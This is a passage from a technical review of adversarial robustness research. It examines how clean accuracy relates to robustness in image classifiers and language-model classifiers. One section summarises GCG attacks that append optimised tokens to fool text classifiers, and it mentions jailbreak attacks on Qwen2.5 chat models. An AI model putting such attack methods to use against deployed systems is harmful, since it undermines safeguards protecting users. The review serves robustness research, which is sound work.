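Nobody has varied these choices one at a time on the same networks, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The 2018 survey has better images and attacks, but the 2016 survey used attacks designed to find something closer to the minimum distortion. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) provides a little evidence on the ranking from four ordinary networks trained on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Under attack, VGG-16 had 41.36% accuracy and the 50-layer ResNet had 45.92%, which agrees with the 2016 ranking. The comparison is not exact because this VGG-16 includes batch normalisation, which the original design lacked.

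### A law fitted to six networks

Su and colleagues summarised their results in a formula. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and clean accuracy A as a fraction, the average ℓ∞ change needed to reach a random class is

distortion = 0.029 × ln(1 − A) + 0.062

The formula gives a distortion of 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% clean accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. Halving the error rate lowers the distortion by 0.02.

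They fitted this line to the six of the 18 networks that are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beats them on both accuracy and robustness. If one frontier network is more accurate than another, it must therefore be less robust, so the line was bound to slope downwards whatever the relationship among all 18 networks. Only its steepness and logarithmic shape come from the data.

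Six of the 18 networks are on the frontier. If accuracy and robustness were unrelated, the average would be three or four. The somewhat higher count hints at a negative relationship, but networks from the same family are not independent draws.

The formula also gives impossible values just beyond the range of the data. Its predicted distance falls to zero at a clean accuracy of 88.2% and is negative above that. The best ordinary ImageNet network that Bunzel lists has 91.0% clean accuracy.

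Networks off the frontier do not all follow its trade-off between accuracy and robustness. One small MobileNet has 59.1% clean accuracy, close to AlexNet's, yet it is among the most fragile of the 18 while AlexNet is the most robust. Su and colleagues conclude that architecture matters more than size for robustness, because networks of one family have similar robustness at different depths. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, deeper networks took slightly larger ℓ∞ changes to fool. The deeper ResNets and DenseNets were also generally more accurate, so accuracy and robustness tended to rise together within a family.

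None of the accurate networks available in 2018 matched AlexNet on this measure, but these results do not support the claim that higher accuracy requires lower robustness. AlexNet differs from NASNet in its layers, size, input resolution and training, and any of these could explain the difference in robustness. Su and colleagues suggest that learning to separate similar classes, such as breeds of dog, makes a network more sensitive to small changes. That is plausible, but attacks on random targets are a poor test of it because a random target is seldom a similar class.

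### Thousands of networks with one recipe

Training all the networks the same way removes some of these differences. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017) did this on CIFAR-10 in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, which reports on 9,360 networks from an automated search. The search program proposes a network design, trains it briefly and uses the result to propose better ones. They trained each network for 10 epochs on 25,000 images, using a one-step attack to alter half the images in every batch. They then measured accuracy on 5,000 validation images under another one-step attack, with a budget of 8/255.

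Accuracy under attack correlated strongly with clean accuracy and only weakly with the number of parameters. Among networks with more than 85% clean accuracy, accuracy under attack still spanned 22 points, though that range depends on a few extreme networks. The standard deviation was 2.6 points, so if the distribution is roughly normal, about 95% of the networks lie within five points of the average. Choosing 5,000 images at random would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, so most of the spread is real variation between the trained networks. Some of it comes from differences in clean accuracy above 85%, and some may come from random seeds, since each design appears to have been trained only once.

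The strong correlation is harder to interpret. Part of it arises because clean accuracy is a factor of robust accuracy. The networks are also not a random sample of designs, because the search favored designs similar to those that had been accurate under attack. High accuracy under a one-step attack can also come from gradient masking.

Cubuk and colleagues also used PGD in a second search, then trained the best design for 100 epochs. It reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 50.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. They compare it with the network of Mądry and colleagues, which reached 87.3% and 50.0%. Because the new network has higher clean accuracy but almost the same robust accuracy, its conditional robustness is lower, at about 54% compared with 57%.

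They suggest that earlier researchers found larger networks more robust because larger networks are more accurate. Kurakin and colleagues had already measured the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy as they widened their network. If width helped only by raising clean accuracy, that ratio would have stayed level.

With adversarial training, the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy rose steadily with network width and approached 1 for one-step attacks at double width. Without adversarial training, the ratio peaked at an intermediate width and then fell, although clean accuracy kept rising.

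A ratio near 1 under a weak attack does not show that a network is robust to stronger attacks. At the usual width and a budget of 8/255, the adversarially trained network had 74.5% accuracy under the one-step attack, a ratio of 0.96. Under an iterative version of that attack, it had 3.0% accuracy, a ratio of 0.04. The ratio still mostly rose with width under iterative attacks, but it stayed far below 1. Kurakin and colleagues trained only one network for each width and training method, so they could not tell whether small irregularities in the trend were due to chance.

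### The clean cost of today's robust models

There are now hundreds of robust models. The RobustBench leaderboard lists their clean accuracy and their accuracy under AutoAttack, but not the accuracy of comparable ordinary networks. Bunzel's VanillaBench, from July 2026, adds that comparison for 186 robust models. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, between the robust models and each of two baselines, the best ordinary model on each dataset and an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture.

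| Benchmark | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

On ImageNet, comparing robust and ordinary models with the same architecture removes more than half of the apparent loss in accuracy. The larger figure is useful to someone who can deploy any available network and wants to know how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a robust one. It is a poor estimate of how adversarial training affects a network's accuracy, because the best ordinary models also have different architectures and far more training data. CoCa, the most accurate ImageNet model in this comparison at 91.0%, was trained on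 billions of images. Bunzel calculates separate figures for models without extra data, but the best ImageNet accuracy in that group is also 91.0%, probably because the leaderboard that supplied the data failed to flag CoCa as using extra data. Bunzel acknowledges that these flags are imperfect.

The architecture-matched figure is closer to the effect of adversarial training, but it probably understates the loss of accuracy for three reasons. First, about half of the matches are substitutes, because nobody had published an ordinary accuracy for the exact design. For example, the reference for WideResNet-70-16, a very large CIFAR-10 network, is the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. The most robust model on the ℓ2 benchmark, with 95.51% clean accuracy, therefore appears to beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.17 points, though a full-size ordinary network might well have been more accurate. Second,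 about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ benchmark used extra training data. Third, for ImageNet, Bunzel chose reference networks with their original training recipes instead of later, improved ones.

Removing the substitutes has little effect on the accuracy drop for CIFAR-10 but reduces it for CIFAR-100 from 17.47 to 13.96 points. Only 10 of the 38 CIFAR-100 models have exact matches, so the reduction may reflect which models remain.

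Within the leaderboard, the more robust models also tend to be more accurate on clean images. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ benchmark, the ten most robust models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98. On ImageNet the averages are 77.94% and 73.12%. Larger networks, more data and newer training methods can raise both robustness and clean accuracy, so this pattern is consistent with the table, where robust models as a group have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

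Clean accuracy still leaves much of the variation in robustness unexplained. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports results for RobustBench models on the same 1,000 ImageNet validation images, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table shows six of these models, with conditional robustness calculated from clean and robust accuracy.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Conditional robustness |
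|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 version | 87.8 | 75.3% | 38.8% | 52% |
| Swin-B, 2024 version | 87.8 | 79.1% | 53.1% | 67% |
| XCiT-S12 | 26.3 | 74.5% | 43.1% | 58% |
| XCiT-M12 | 46.4 | 75.3% | 47.0% | 62% |
| XCiT-L12 | 103.8 | 75.8% | 49.6% | 65% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50.3 | 75.0% | 53.6% | 71% |

The 2022 Swin-B and the ConvNeXt-S have almost the same clean accuracy, but their accuracy under AutoAttack differs by 14.8 points, far more than the choice of 1,000 images could explain. The two versions of Swin-B have the same number of parameters, so the difference between them must come mainly from training. The three XCiT networks come from one research team and differ mainly in size. From the smallest to the largest, clean accuracy rises by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 6.5. Under the same split as before, only 0.8 points of the gain in robust accuracy come from clean accuracy and 5.7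 from conditional robustness.

### Language-model classifiers

Families of language models that share a design and training data but vary widely in size are useful for studying scale. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned models from two such families into text classifiers. The Pythia models range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The tasks include detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding which of two words is longer.

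Howe and colleagues' main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses gradients to choose ten tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds them to the end of the text. Unlike image attacks, it isn't limited to a small numerical change, so they checked, by construction or by reading samples, that the added text left the true label unchanged. They count an attack as successful only if the classifier was right beforehand, so their success rate is one minus conditional robustness.

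Without adversarial training, larger Pythia models were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, clean accuracy rose from 86.1% for the smallest model to 95.5% for the largest, and the attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to under 20%. On the word-length task, clean accuracy rose from 87.6% to 96.0%, with no clear gain in robustness. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was less robust than one with 124 million, although all sizes had at least 98% clean accuracy. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

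How much robustness improves along with clean accuracy depends on the task. Across the same range of models, clean accuracy rose by eight or nine points on both film reviews and the word-length task, but robustness rose substantially only on film reviews. Howe and colleagues trained at least three classifiers of each size and plotted the median, so a single bad run probably doesn't explain the difference.

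Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, while clean accuracy usually held steady or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. The protection extended to a different attack that also adds text to the end of the input, but no model reliably resisted text added to the beginning.

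In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed these data with a preregistered method to estimate how much computation adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate down to 10% while keeping clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. On spam, all 16 runs, two at each of eight sizes, reached this target. The computation required grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Pretraining computation grows in proportion to size for these models, so larger models needed less adversarial training relative to their pretraining.

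A two-point allowance is generous for spam, though, because a classifier with 99% accuracy could fall to 97%, tripling its error rate, and still count as unchanged. The number of training rounds also varied with model size, from 60 for the smallest to 5 for the largest, which Canale says probably makes the exponent too low. Models trained against random added tokens instead of GCG did not meet the target at any size, so the exponent is specific to the defence as well as to the family of models.

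*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) extends the question to chat models, which generate text instead of choosing a class. It compares Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Per unit of the attacker's computation, the largest model was 19.7 times less exploitable than the smallest under GCG, but only 2.6 times less under JailBroken, an attack that needs little computation. Querying a larger model takes more computation, so part of both gains comes from this added computation and not from the model being harder to fool.

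### What a correlation across models can show

The choice of models can change the sign of the correlation even when every measurement is accurate. The 100-class ImageNet networks in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* illustrate this because they include an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each of four architectures. The table gives their accuracies at the smallest training budget, 0.25.

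| Architecture | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: under attack | Adversarially trained: clean | Adversarially trained: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.00% | 45.92% | 79.28% | 73.60% |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.50% | 51.44% | 80.22% | 74.88% |
| DenseNet-161 | 83.30% | 57.48% | 83.24% | 78.32% |
| VGG-16 | 82.52% | 41.36% | 80.02% | 74.56% |

The correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack is 0.999 among the four adversarially trained networks, 0.31 among the four ordinary ones, and −0.06 among all eight. Four networks are too few to estimate a general correlation, but the same arithmetic applies to larger surveys. The 0.999 correlation is also almost no evidence about robustness, since conditional robustness is between 92.8% and 94.1% for all four adversarially trained networks.

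Comparing the two versions of each architecture is much more informative. In three of the four architectures, adversarial training changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 21 to 28 points. The fourth, VGG-16, gained 33 points under attack but lost 2.5 points of clean accuracy. At this small budget, robustness can therefore improve greatly with almost no change in clean accuracy. Larger budgets lower clean accuracy more, and ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 3 has a clean accuracy of 69.88%.

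A survey can disprove the claim that clean accuracy determines robustness by including two models with equal accuracy and very different robustness. It can also show which combinations of accuracy and robustness researchers have already achieved. Su and colleagues' frontier is useful for that purpose, but its slope does not measure the effect of making a network more accurate.

It is hard to predict from a survey how changing a model will affect its robustness, because architecture, data and training recipe tend to vary along with accuracy. Statistical adjustment helps only if the survey includes models that combine these features in different ways. In Su and colleagues' survey, all the networks with more than 80% clean accuracy belong to the Inception and NASNet families, so no adjustment can separate the effect of high accuracy from the effect of those designs. Adding more networks from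 the same families or attacking more images would not solve this problem.

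## Experiments that change data, label noise or model size

Researchers can avoid the main weakness of these surveys by training networks specifically for the comparison and changing one thing at a time. If two groups of networks share an architecture and training recipe and differ only in the number of training images, a consistent difference in robustness must come from the extra images or from something that changes with them. Researchers therefore still need to check each experiment for such side effects.

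### More training images

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, trained small convolutional networks on 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks per training set size. They kept the architecture and number of epochs fixed. Their main attack was a version of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), 40 steps and five random starts. They attacked 1,000 test images and calculated the success rate only on those the network had classified correctly, so it equals one minus conditional robustness.

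The experiments used four datasets. FONTS is a synthetic set of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. The others were EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of faces, which the networks sorted into male and female).

The experiment depends on distinguishing adversarial examples on the data manifold, which is the set of realistic inputs, from those off it. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, but its letter, its typeface and six numbers for shift, shear, scale and rotation determine all of them. Realistic images therefore make up a tiny, low-dimensional part of the space of possible images. An ordinary attack changes each pixel separately and can easily leave the manifold, for instance by adding grey specks to a background that is always black.

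An on-manifold attack instead changes the numbers that generate the image. The program that draws FONTS images is differentiable, so the attack can compute how the classifier's loss changes with, for example, the letter's angle, and adjust the angle to raise the loss. The result is another image that the dataset could have contained. Nobody knows the generating numbers for the other datasets, so Stutz and colleagues approximated them with generative models. These models compress an image into a short code and turn codes back into images, and the attack alters the code. Each class has its own model, which is meant to keep the true label the same.

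Ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold. For each one on FONTS, Stutz and colleagues searched for the nearest image on the manifold. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold, as it would with a tilted boundary. They argue that a well-trained network has near-zero loss on all realistic images close to the original, so the loss rises fastest in directions that lead away from the manifold.

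More training data lowered both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks. The two were closely related on FONTS and EMNIST, and less closely on Fashion-MNIST, where the generative models were less accurate. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation. Some link is almost unavoidable, because the attack searches for errors on images that could have been in the test set, and a more accurate network makes fewer errors on such images. But the link need not be strong. On the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, a very large drop in errors brought only a modest gain in robustness.

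The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed as test error fell, except in adversarially trained networks. The same pattern appeared with ℓ2 attacks and three other architectures. On FONTS, training with on-manifold adversarial examples raised clean accuracy, especially when there were few training images, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because the ordinary attack nearly always worked. In networks without convolutional layers, its success rate stayed close to 100% for every size of training set. If an attack succeeds on almost every image, the images could become somewhat harder to attack without changing the success rate. Two checks partly address this. On CelebA, the average size of the perturbation gave the same result as the success rate. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack succeeded less often, which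 left more room for change, and its success rate was also roughly flat. That attack compares logits directly instead of using the cross-entropy loss, so larger logits probably don't explain the result either.

Adversarially trained networks became more accurate and more robust with more data. The independence of accuracy and robustness that Stutz and colleagues report therefore applies to networks with little robustness. On FONTS, adversarial training needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy. Adding on-manifold examples to adversarial training raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness.

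The networks trained on more images also received more weight updates. All networks trained for 20 epochs in batches of 100, so a network with 250 images received about 50 updates and one with 40,000 images received 8,000. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) comes closer to separating data from training time. It uses CIFAR-10 networks whose design limits how fast their output can change as the input changes, so their robustness can be certified. With a fixed dataset, clean accuracy and certified robust accuracy both levelled off as the number of epochs grew. More data raised them further, though each doubling helped less than the one before. Extra updates alone are therefore unlikely to explain why the adversarially trained networks improved.

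The on-manifold results also depend on how good the generative models are. When Stutz and colleagues used one generative model for all classes, some attacks turned an image into a different class, and training on the attacked images slightly lowered clean accuracy instead of raising it. On CelebA, most on-manifold examples did not look very realistic, although the attack's success rate still fell as test error fell. The images in these experiments are small and simple, and the manifold of ordinary photographs is much harder to approximate.

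Stutz and colleagues also dispute the trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. They count a perturbed input as an adversarial example only if the original class is still the most probable one. In the Tsipras model, an attacker who reverses the weak features makes the other class more probable, so by this definition the true label has changed and the attack is invalid. The theorem still holds for an attacker who is allowed to make such changes, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their objection depends on the definition.

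### Memorised label noise

Adding wrong labels to the training set is a more direct way to make a network overfit. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) started with a toy problem. They made 4,000 training images by adding random pixel noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. They trained a network until it reproduced every label, including the flipped ones, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at a budget of 64/255.

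With strong pixel noise, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of label noise levels, while adversarial error (one minus robust accuracy) rose sharply. With weak pixel noise, the images of each digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels, and both errors stayed low. This suggests that the harm comes from memorising wrong labels and not just from having them in the training set. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the images also differ in how noisy they are.

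A comparison within one training run avoids that problem. After 20 iterations, the network had learned to tell the digits apart but had not yet fitted the wrong labels, and it had few adversarial examples. By iteration 160, it had fitted all the wrong labels and had many more adversarial examples. Most of these lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, as the theorem about memorised label noise would predict.

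Sanyal and colleagues replaced a share of the training labels in the full MNIST dataset with random ones and trained a convolutional network for 60 epochs. Adversarial error again rose sharply with label noise, while test error rose much more slowly. Some of the rise in adversarial error comes from the higher test error. Label noise also tends to require longer training and a more complicated decision boundary, so this experiment cannot show which of these changes makes the network easier to attack.

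Adversarial training has the opposite effect on fit. Sanyal and colleagues report the clean accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different ℓ2 perturbation budgets.

| Training budget | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 99.98% | 95.25% | 4.73 |
| 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | 4.46 |
| 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | 4.41 |

Between the first and last rows, training accuracy falls by 13.95 points and test accuracy by 13.63, so the gap between them hardly changes. The networks lose accuracy on new images because they fit the training images less well. The table does not include robust accuracy, so it cannot show how much robustness accompanied each drop in training accuracy.

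Sanyal and colleagues argue that adversarially trained networks, unlike ordinary ones, fail to memorise mislabelled images and rare but correctly labelled ones, such as an unusual breed of cat. Not memorising the mislabelled images improves robustness, but not memorising the rare ones lowers clean accuracy because the test set contains similar images. In support, they gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training set. An ordinary network fitted every label, while an adversarially trained one got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels.

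Adversarial training reduced memorisation here, and the errors were heavily concentrated on mislabelled images, but the network still memorised most of the noise. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so about 9,000 received random labels, of which about 8,100 would have been wrong. The network failed to fit 994 of these false labels, so it fitted roughly seven in eight.

Sanyal and colleagues also varied how specific the labels were, while keeping them all correct. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 broader ones. They trained one network on the 100 narrow classes and summed its logits within each broad class, and trained another on the broad classes directly. The first network had lower adversarial error at every budget, which they attribute to better internal representations. However, summing logits can make them larger, which can weaken PGD, so confirming the gain would require testing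 at several logit scales.

### Wider networks

Wu and colleagues adversarially trained 34-layer networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with three networks for each setting, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives their averages for standard adversarial training and for TRADES, which adds a penalty for unstable predictions to the ordinary loss. The weight on that penalty, λ, is set to its usual value of 6. Conditional robustness is calculated from clean and robust accuracy.

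| Training | Width | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Perturbation stability | Conditional robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1 | 76.26% | 47.81% | 69.33% | 62.7% |
| TRADES | 5 | 84.44% | 54.45% | 68.27% | 64.5% |
| TRADES | 10 | 84.90% | 54.18% | 67.25% | 63.8% |
| Standard | 1 | 77.30% | 47.99% | 66.48% | 62.1% |
| Standard | 5 | 85.82% | 50.87% | 62.23% | 59.3% |
| Standard | 10 | 85.62% | 50.12% | 61.62% | 58.5% |

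The widest networks were 8 to 9 points more accurate than the narrowest on clean images, but their predictions were less stable. Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations and that the real trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability. Conditional robustness fits this account less well, since under TRADES it is slightly higher in the wider networks despite their lower stability.

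The difference comes from wrong predictions. Robust inputs are both correct and stable, so subtracting robust accuracy from stability gives the share of inputs that are stable but wrong. For the narrowest TRADES network, this is 21.5% of all inputs, or 91% of its errors, which is surprisingly high. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, also measured stability for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and only about 3% of its errors were stable.

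The difference in attacks probably explains this. Ding and colleagues used an attack that pushes each prediction away from the network's original one. If Wu and colleagues reused the attack from their robust accuracy test, it pushed predictions away from the true label, and would probably leave predictions that were already wrong unchanged. Nearly every error would then count as stable, so making fewer errors would by itself lower a network's measured stability. Measured with Ding and colleagues' attack, stability would probably be close to robust accuracy and rise with network width under TRADES.

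With standard adversarial training, conditional robustness fell from 62.1% to 58.5% as width increased. But the widest network also classified about 8% more of the test images correctly. If most of these extra images were easy to attack, they could account for the whole drop without the other images becoming easier to attack.

Wu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the input, and this bound grows with the square root of the width. The bound alone does not show that wider networks are less stable, but the researchers did measure larger gradients in them.

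In the widest TRADES network, raising λ from 6 to 18 increased robust accuracy under PGD from 54.18% to 56.43% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.90% to 82.21%, so conditional robustness rose from 63.8% to 68.6%. The best λ was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10, so comparing widths at one fixed λ also compares well-tuned networks with badly tuned ones. Tuning also helped under AutoAttack, where a method that adjusts λ automatically reached 54.73% robust accuracy, compared with 53.08% for ordinary TRADES on the same architecture.

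Stability also fell as training went on. Fewer errors could again explain part of this fall. But robust accuracy also fell late in training, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to lost stability rather than lost clean accuracy. Fewer errors cannot lower robust accuracy, so the networks must have become unstable on some images where they had been stable earlier.

Ding and colleagues also recorded accuracy on the training set, which shows how a network's width affects its fit to the training data. The table gives their results for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with one network for each width.

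| Width | Training images, clean | Training images, under attack | Test images, clean | Test images, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 56.1% | 32.4% | 57.1% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 81.4% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 45.5% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 90.3% | 85.4% | 43.2% |

From width 0.25 to width 1, all four figures rise. From width 1 to width 4, accuracy under attack rises by 40 points on the training images but falls by 2.3 points on the test images, even though clean test accuracy rises by 7 points. Newly correct images that are easy to attack don't change accuracy under attack, so the drop means that the widest network lost robustness on some test images. The resistance to attack it learned on the training images did not carry over to new ones.

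### The same labels with different images

The effect of width also depends on the images. When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 images with greatly increased contrast, increasing the network's width from 1 to 4 raised clean test accuracy from 76.6% to 80.4% and accuracy under attack from 74.9% to 78.1%.

Their study focused mainly on changing the images. They made MNIST more like photographs by blurring the edges of the digits, and CIFAR-10 more like MNIST by pushing every colour value towards 0 or 1, which they call saturation. They ran an edge detector on Fashion-MNIST to turn its pictures into line drawings. For each version, they trained new networks and tested them on images altered in the same way. The attack budget was 0.3 for the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST versions and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

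| Images | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, under attack | Conditional robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% | 95.9% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% | 84.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% | 50.6% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.7% | 81.2% | 65.3% | 80.4% |
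| Fashion-MNIST, edges only | 88.3% | 87.2% | 86.6% | 99.3% |

When the distribution of the images changed, the clean accuracy of ordinary networks stayed nearly level, while the robustness of adversarially trained networks changed. Ding and colleagues conclude that robustness is much more sensitive than clean accuracy to the distribution. However, the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network can also change. On CIFAR-10, saturating the images raised that network's robust accuracy by 36 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 5.5.

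The MNIST result is closer to a matched comparison, because smoothing lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy by only 1.3 points while lowering its robust accuracy by 12.0. Under the split used earlier, about 1.2 of those 12 points come from lower clean accuracy and the other 10.8 from lower conditional robustness.

Saturation also changes how much an attacker can achieve with a perturbation of a given size. Saturation at level 16 moves colour values of 0.4 and 0.6 to about 0.09 and 0.91. The difference between them grows from 0.2 to about 0.82, while the attacker can still change each value by only 0.03.

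However, greater distances between images only partly explain the differences in robustness. Ding and colleagues reduced the contrast of original and black-and-white MNIST images until the average distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. Robust accuracy was still 90.3% for the smoothed images, 95.5% for the originals and 98.6% for the black-and-white ones. They also tested whether saturated images are harder to attack because colour values must stay between 0 and 1, but letting the attack exceed those limits made almost no difference.

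A simple example in their paper shows that rearranging the inputs can change robustness without affecting accuracy. In the example, inputs fill a cube evenly, with each of d coordinates between 0 and 1, and the class depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds one half. A perfect classifier is vulnerable only when that coordinate is within ε of one half, which is true of a share 2ε of inputs. A reversible rearrangement of the inputs then makes the class depend on whether the average of all the coordinates exceeds one half. A perfect classifier still makes no errors, but the vulnerable share is now at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the vulnerable share rises from about 6% to at least 91%.

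Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that both the images and the task affect robustness. They blended each MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, then trained some networks on the digit labels and others on the object labels. Both groups saw the same kind of image and started from the same 20 sets of random weights. They measured robustness as the area under the accuracy-perturbation curve divided by clean accuracy, which is conditional robustness averaged over a range of budgets. They used only a single-step attack on networks without adversarial training, so the size of the difference between the groups may not hold under stronger attacks.

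### Matched accuracy and transferred attacks

Changing the model sometimes leaves clean accuracy almost the same, even when researchers don't deliberately match it. In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) trained four networks on MNIST that classify an image by comparing it with 2,000 learned patterns. The networks differ in a power, n, which controls how strongly the best-matching patterns dominate the answer. At low n, the network is equivalent to an ordinary one and its patterns are fragments that several digits share, while at high n most of the patterns resemble whole digits.

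Clean error was 1.51% at n = 2, 1.44% at n = 3, 1.61% at n = 20 and 1.80% at n = 30. For each network, Krotov and Hopfield altered all 10,000 test images step by step until each one had just crossed the boundary into the network's second-choice class, then tested the other networks on these images. Images made against the n = 2 network fooled the n = 3 network, and vice versa, but the n = 30 network still classified 97% of the images from both correctly. The n = 30 network had the highest clean error of the four, so better clean accuracy cannot explain this result.

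A transferred attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a direct one because it tests only whether two networks share weaknesses. The images cross the decision boundary of the network they were made against. If they don't fool a second network, its boundary lies elsewhere but may still be as close to the original images in some other direction. Accuracy on transferred images is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and often a very loose one. In the experiments of Stutz and colleagues on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, success rates of 80% or more for direct attacks could drop to 10% or less when the adversarial examples came from another network.

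Like the other networks, the one with n = 30 misclassified about 99% of the images made against it. Those images looked like blends of two digits, while the ones made against the networks with low n looked like the original digit with a little noise. This suggests that fooling the network with n = 30 takes a larger change, which would be evidence of robustness. But Krotov and Hopfield do not report the sizes of the changes, and a more efficient attack might find smaller ones.

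### Larger models and datasets

Researchers have since varied data and model size on a much larger scale. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes adversarial training of networks of different sizes on sets of synthetic CIFAR-10 images that varied in number and quality. Each network trained on each image only once. This limited memorisation, a side effect of small datasets, but it also made the number of updates grow in proportion to the amount of data. Robust accuracy rose with both network size and data and levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the adversarial images also fool people.

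Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their attacks included images with geometric patterns, added noise or other corruptions, and artistic versions of familiar objects. They did not limit the size of the changes or use the models' gradients, so they did not test whether Stutz and colleagues' result for small perturbations holds in larger models.

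The average attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in model size. It was again measured mostly on images that the model first classified correctly. The two figures come from separate fits to the same 36 models, and the larger models also tended to have more training data, so neither figure isolates the effect of one factor. Attacks on the most robust model, DINOv2-G, had a success rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data were not quite as robust, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to the careful selection of DINOv2's training images.

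The closest thing to a controlled experiment in their survey is a comparison of CLIP models, which learn from images paired with captions. Among CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on more data were almost always more robust. Stutz and colleagues found flat success rates for ordinary attacks, but their on-manifold results would lead one to expect the CLIP result if corrupted photographs and drawings are closer to realistic images than pixel-level perturbations are.

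## Following one model through training

Researchers can save copies of a network, called checkpoints, as it trains. The checkpoints share the same architecture, training data and random seed, so these factors cannot explain why a late checkpoint is more robust than an early one, though any of them could explain a difference in robustness between two published models.

During training, the network also fits its training data more closely, its weights and logits usually grow, and many training schedules cut the learning rate partway through. A jump in robustness just after such a cut may have little to do with how long the network has trained. Larger logits can also weaken an attack. All checkpoints from a single run share one seed, so even fifty of them can't replace a second run.

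### Delayed robustness

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tested networks on adversarial examples throughout training but did not train on them. Accuracy on these examples rose long after training and test accuracy had levelled off. They called this delayed robustness, by analogy with grokking, in which test accuracy rises long after a network has fitted its training set.

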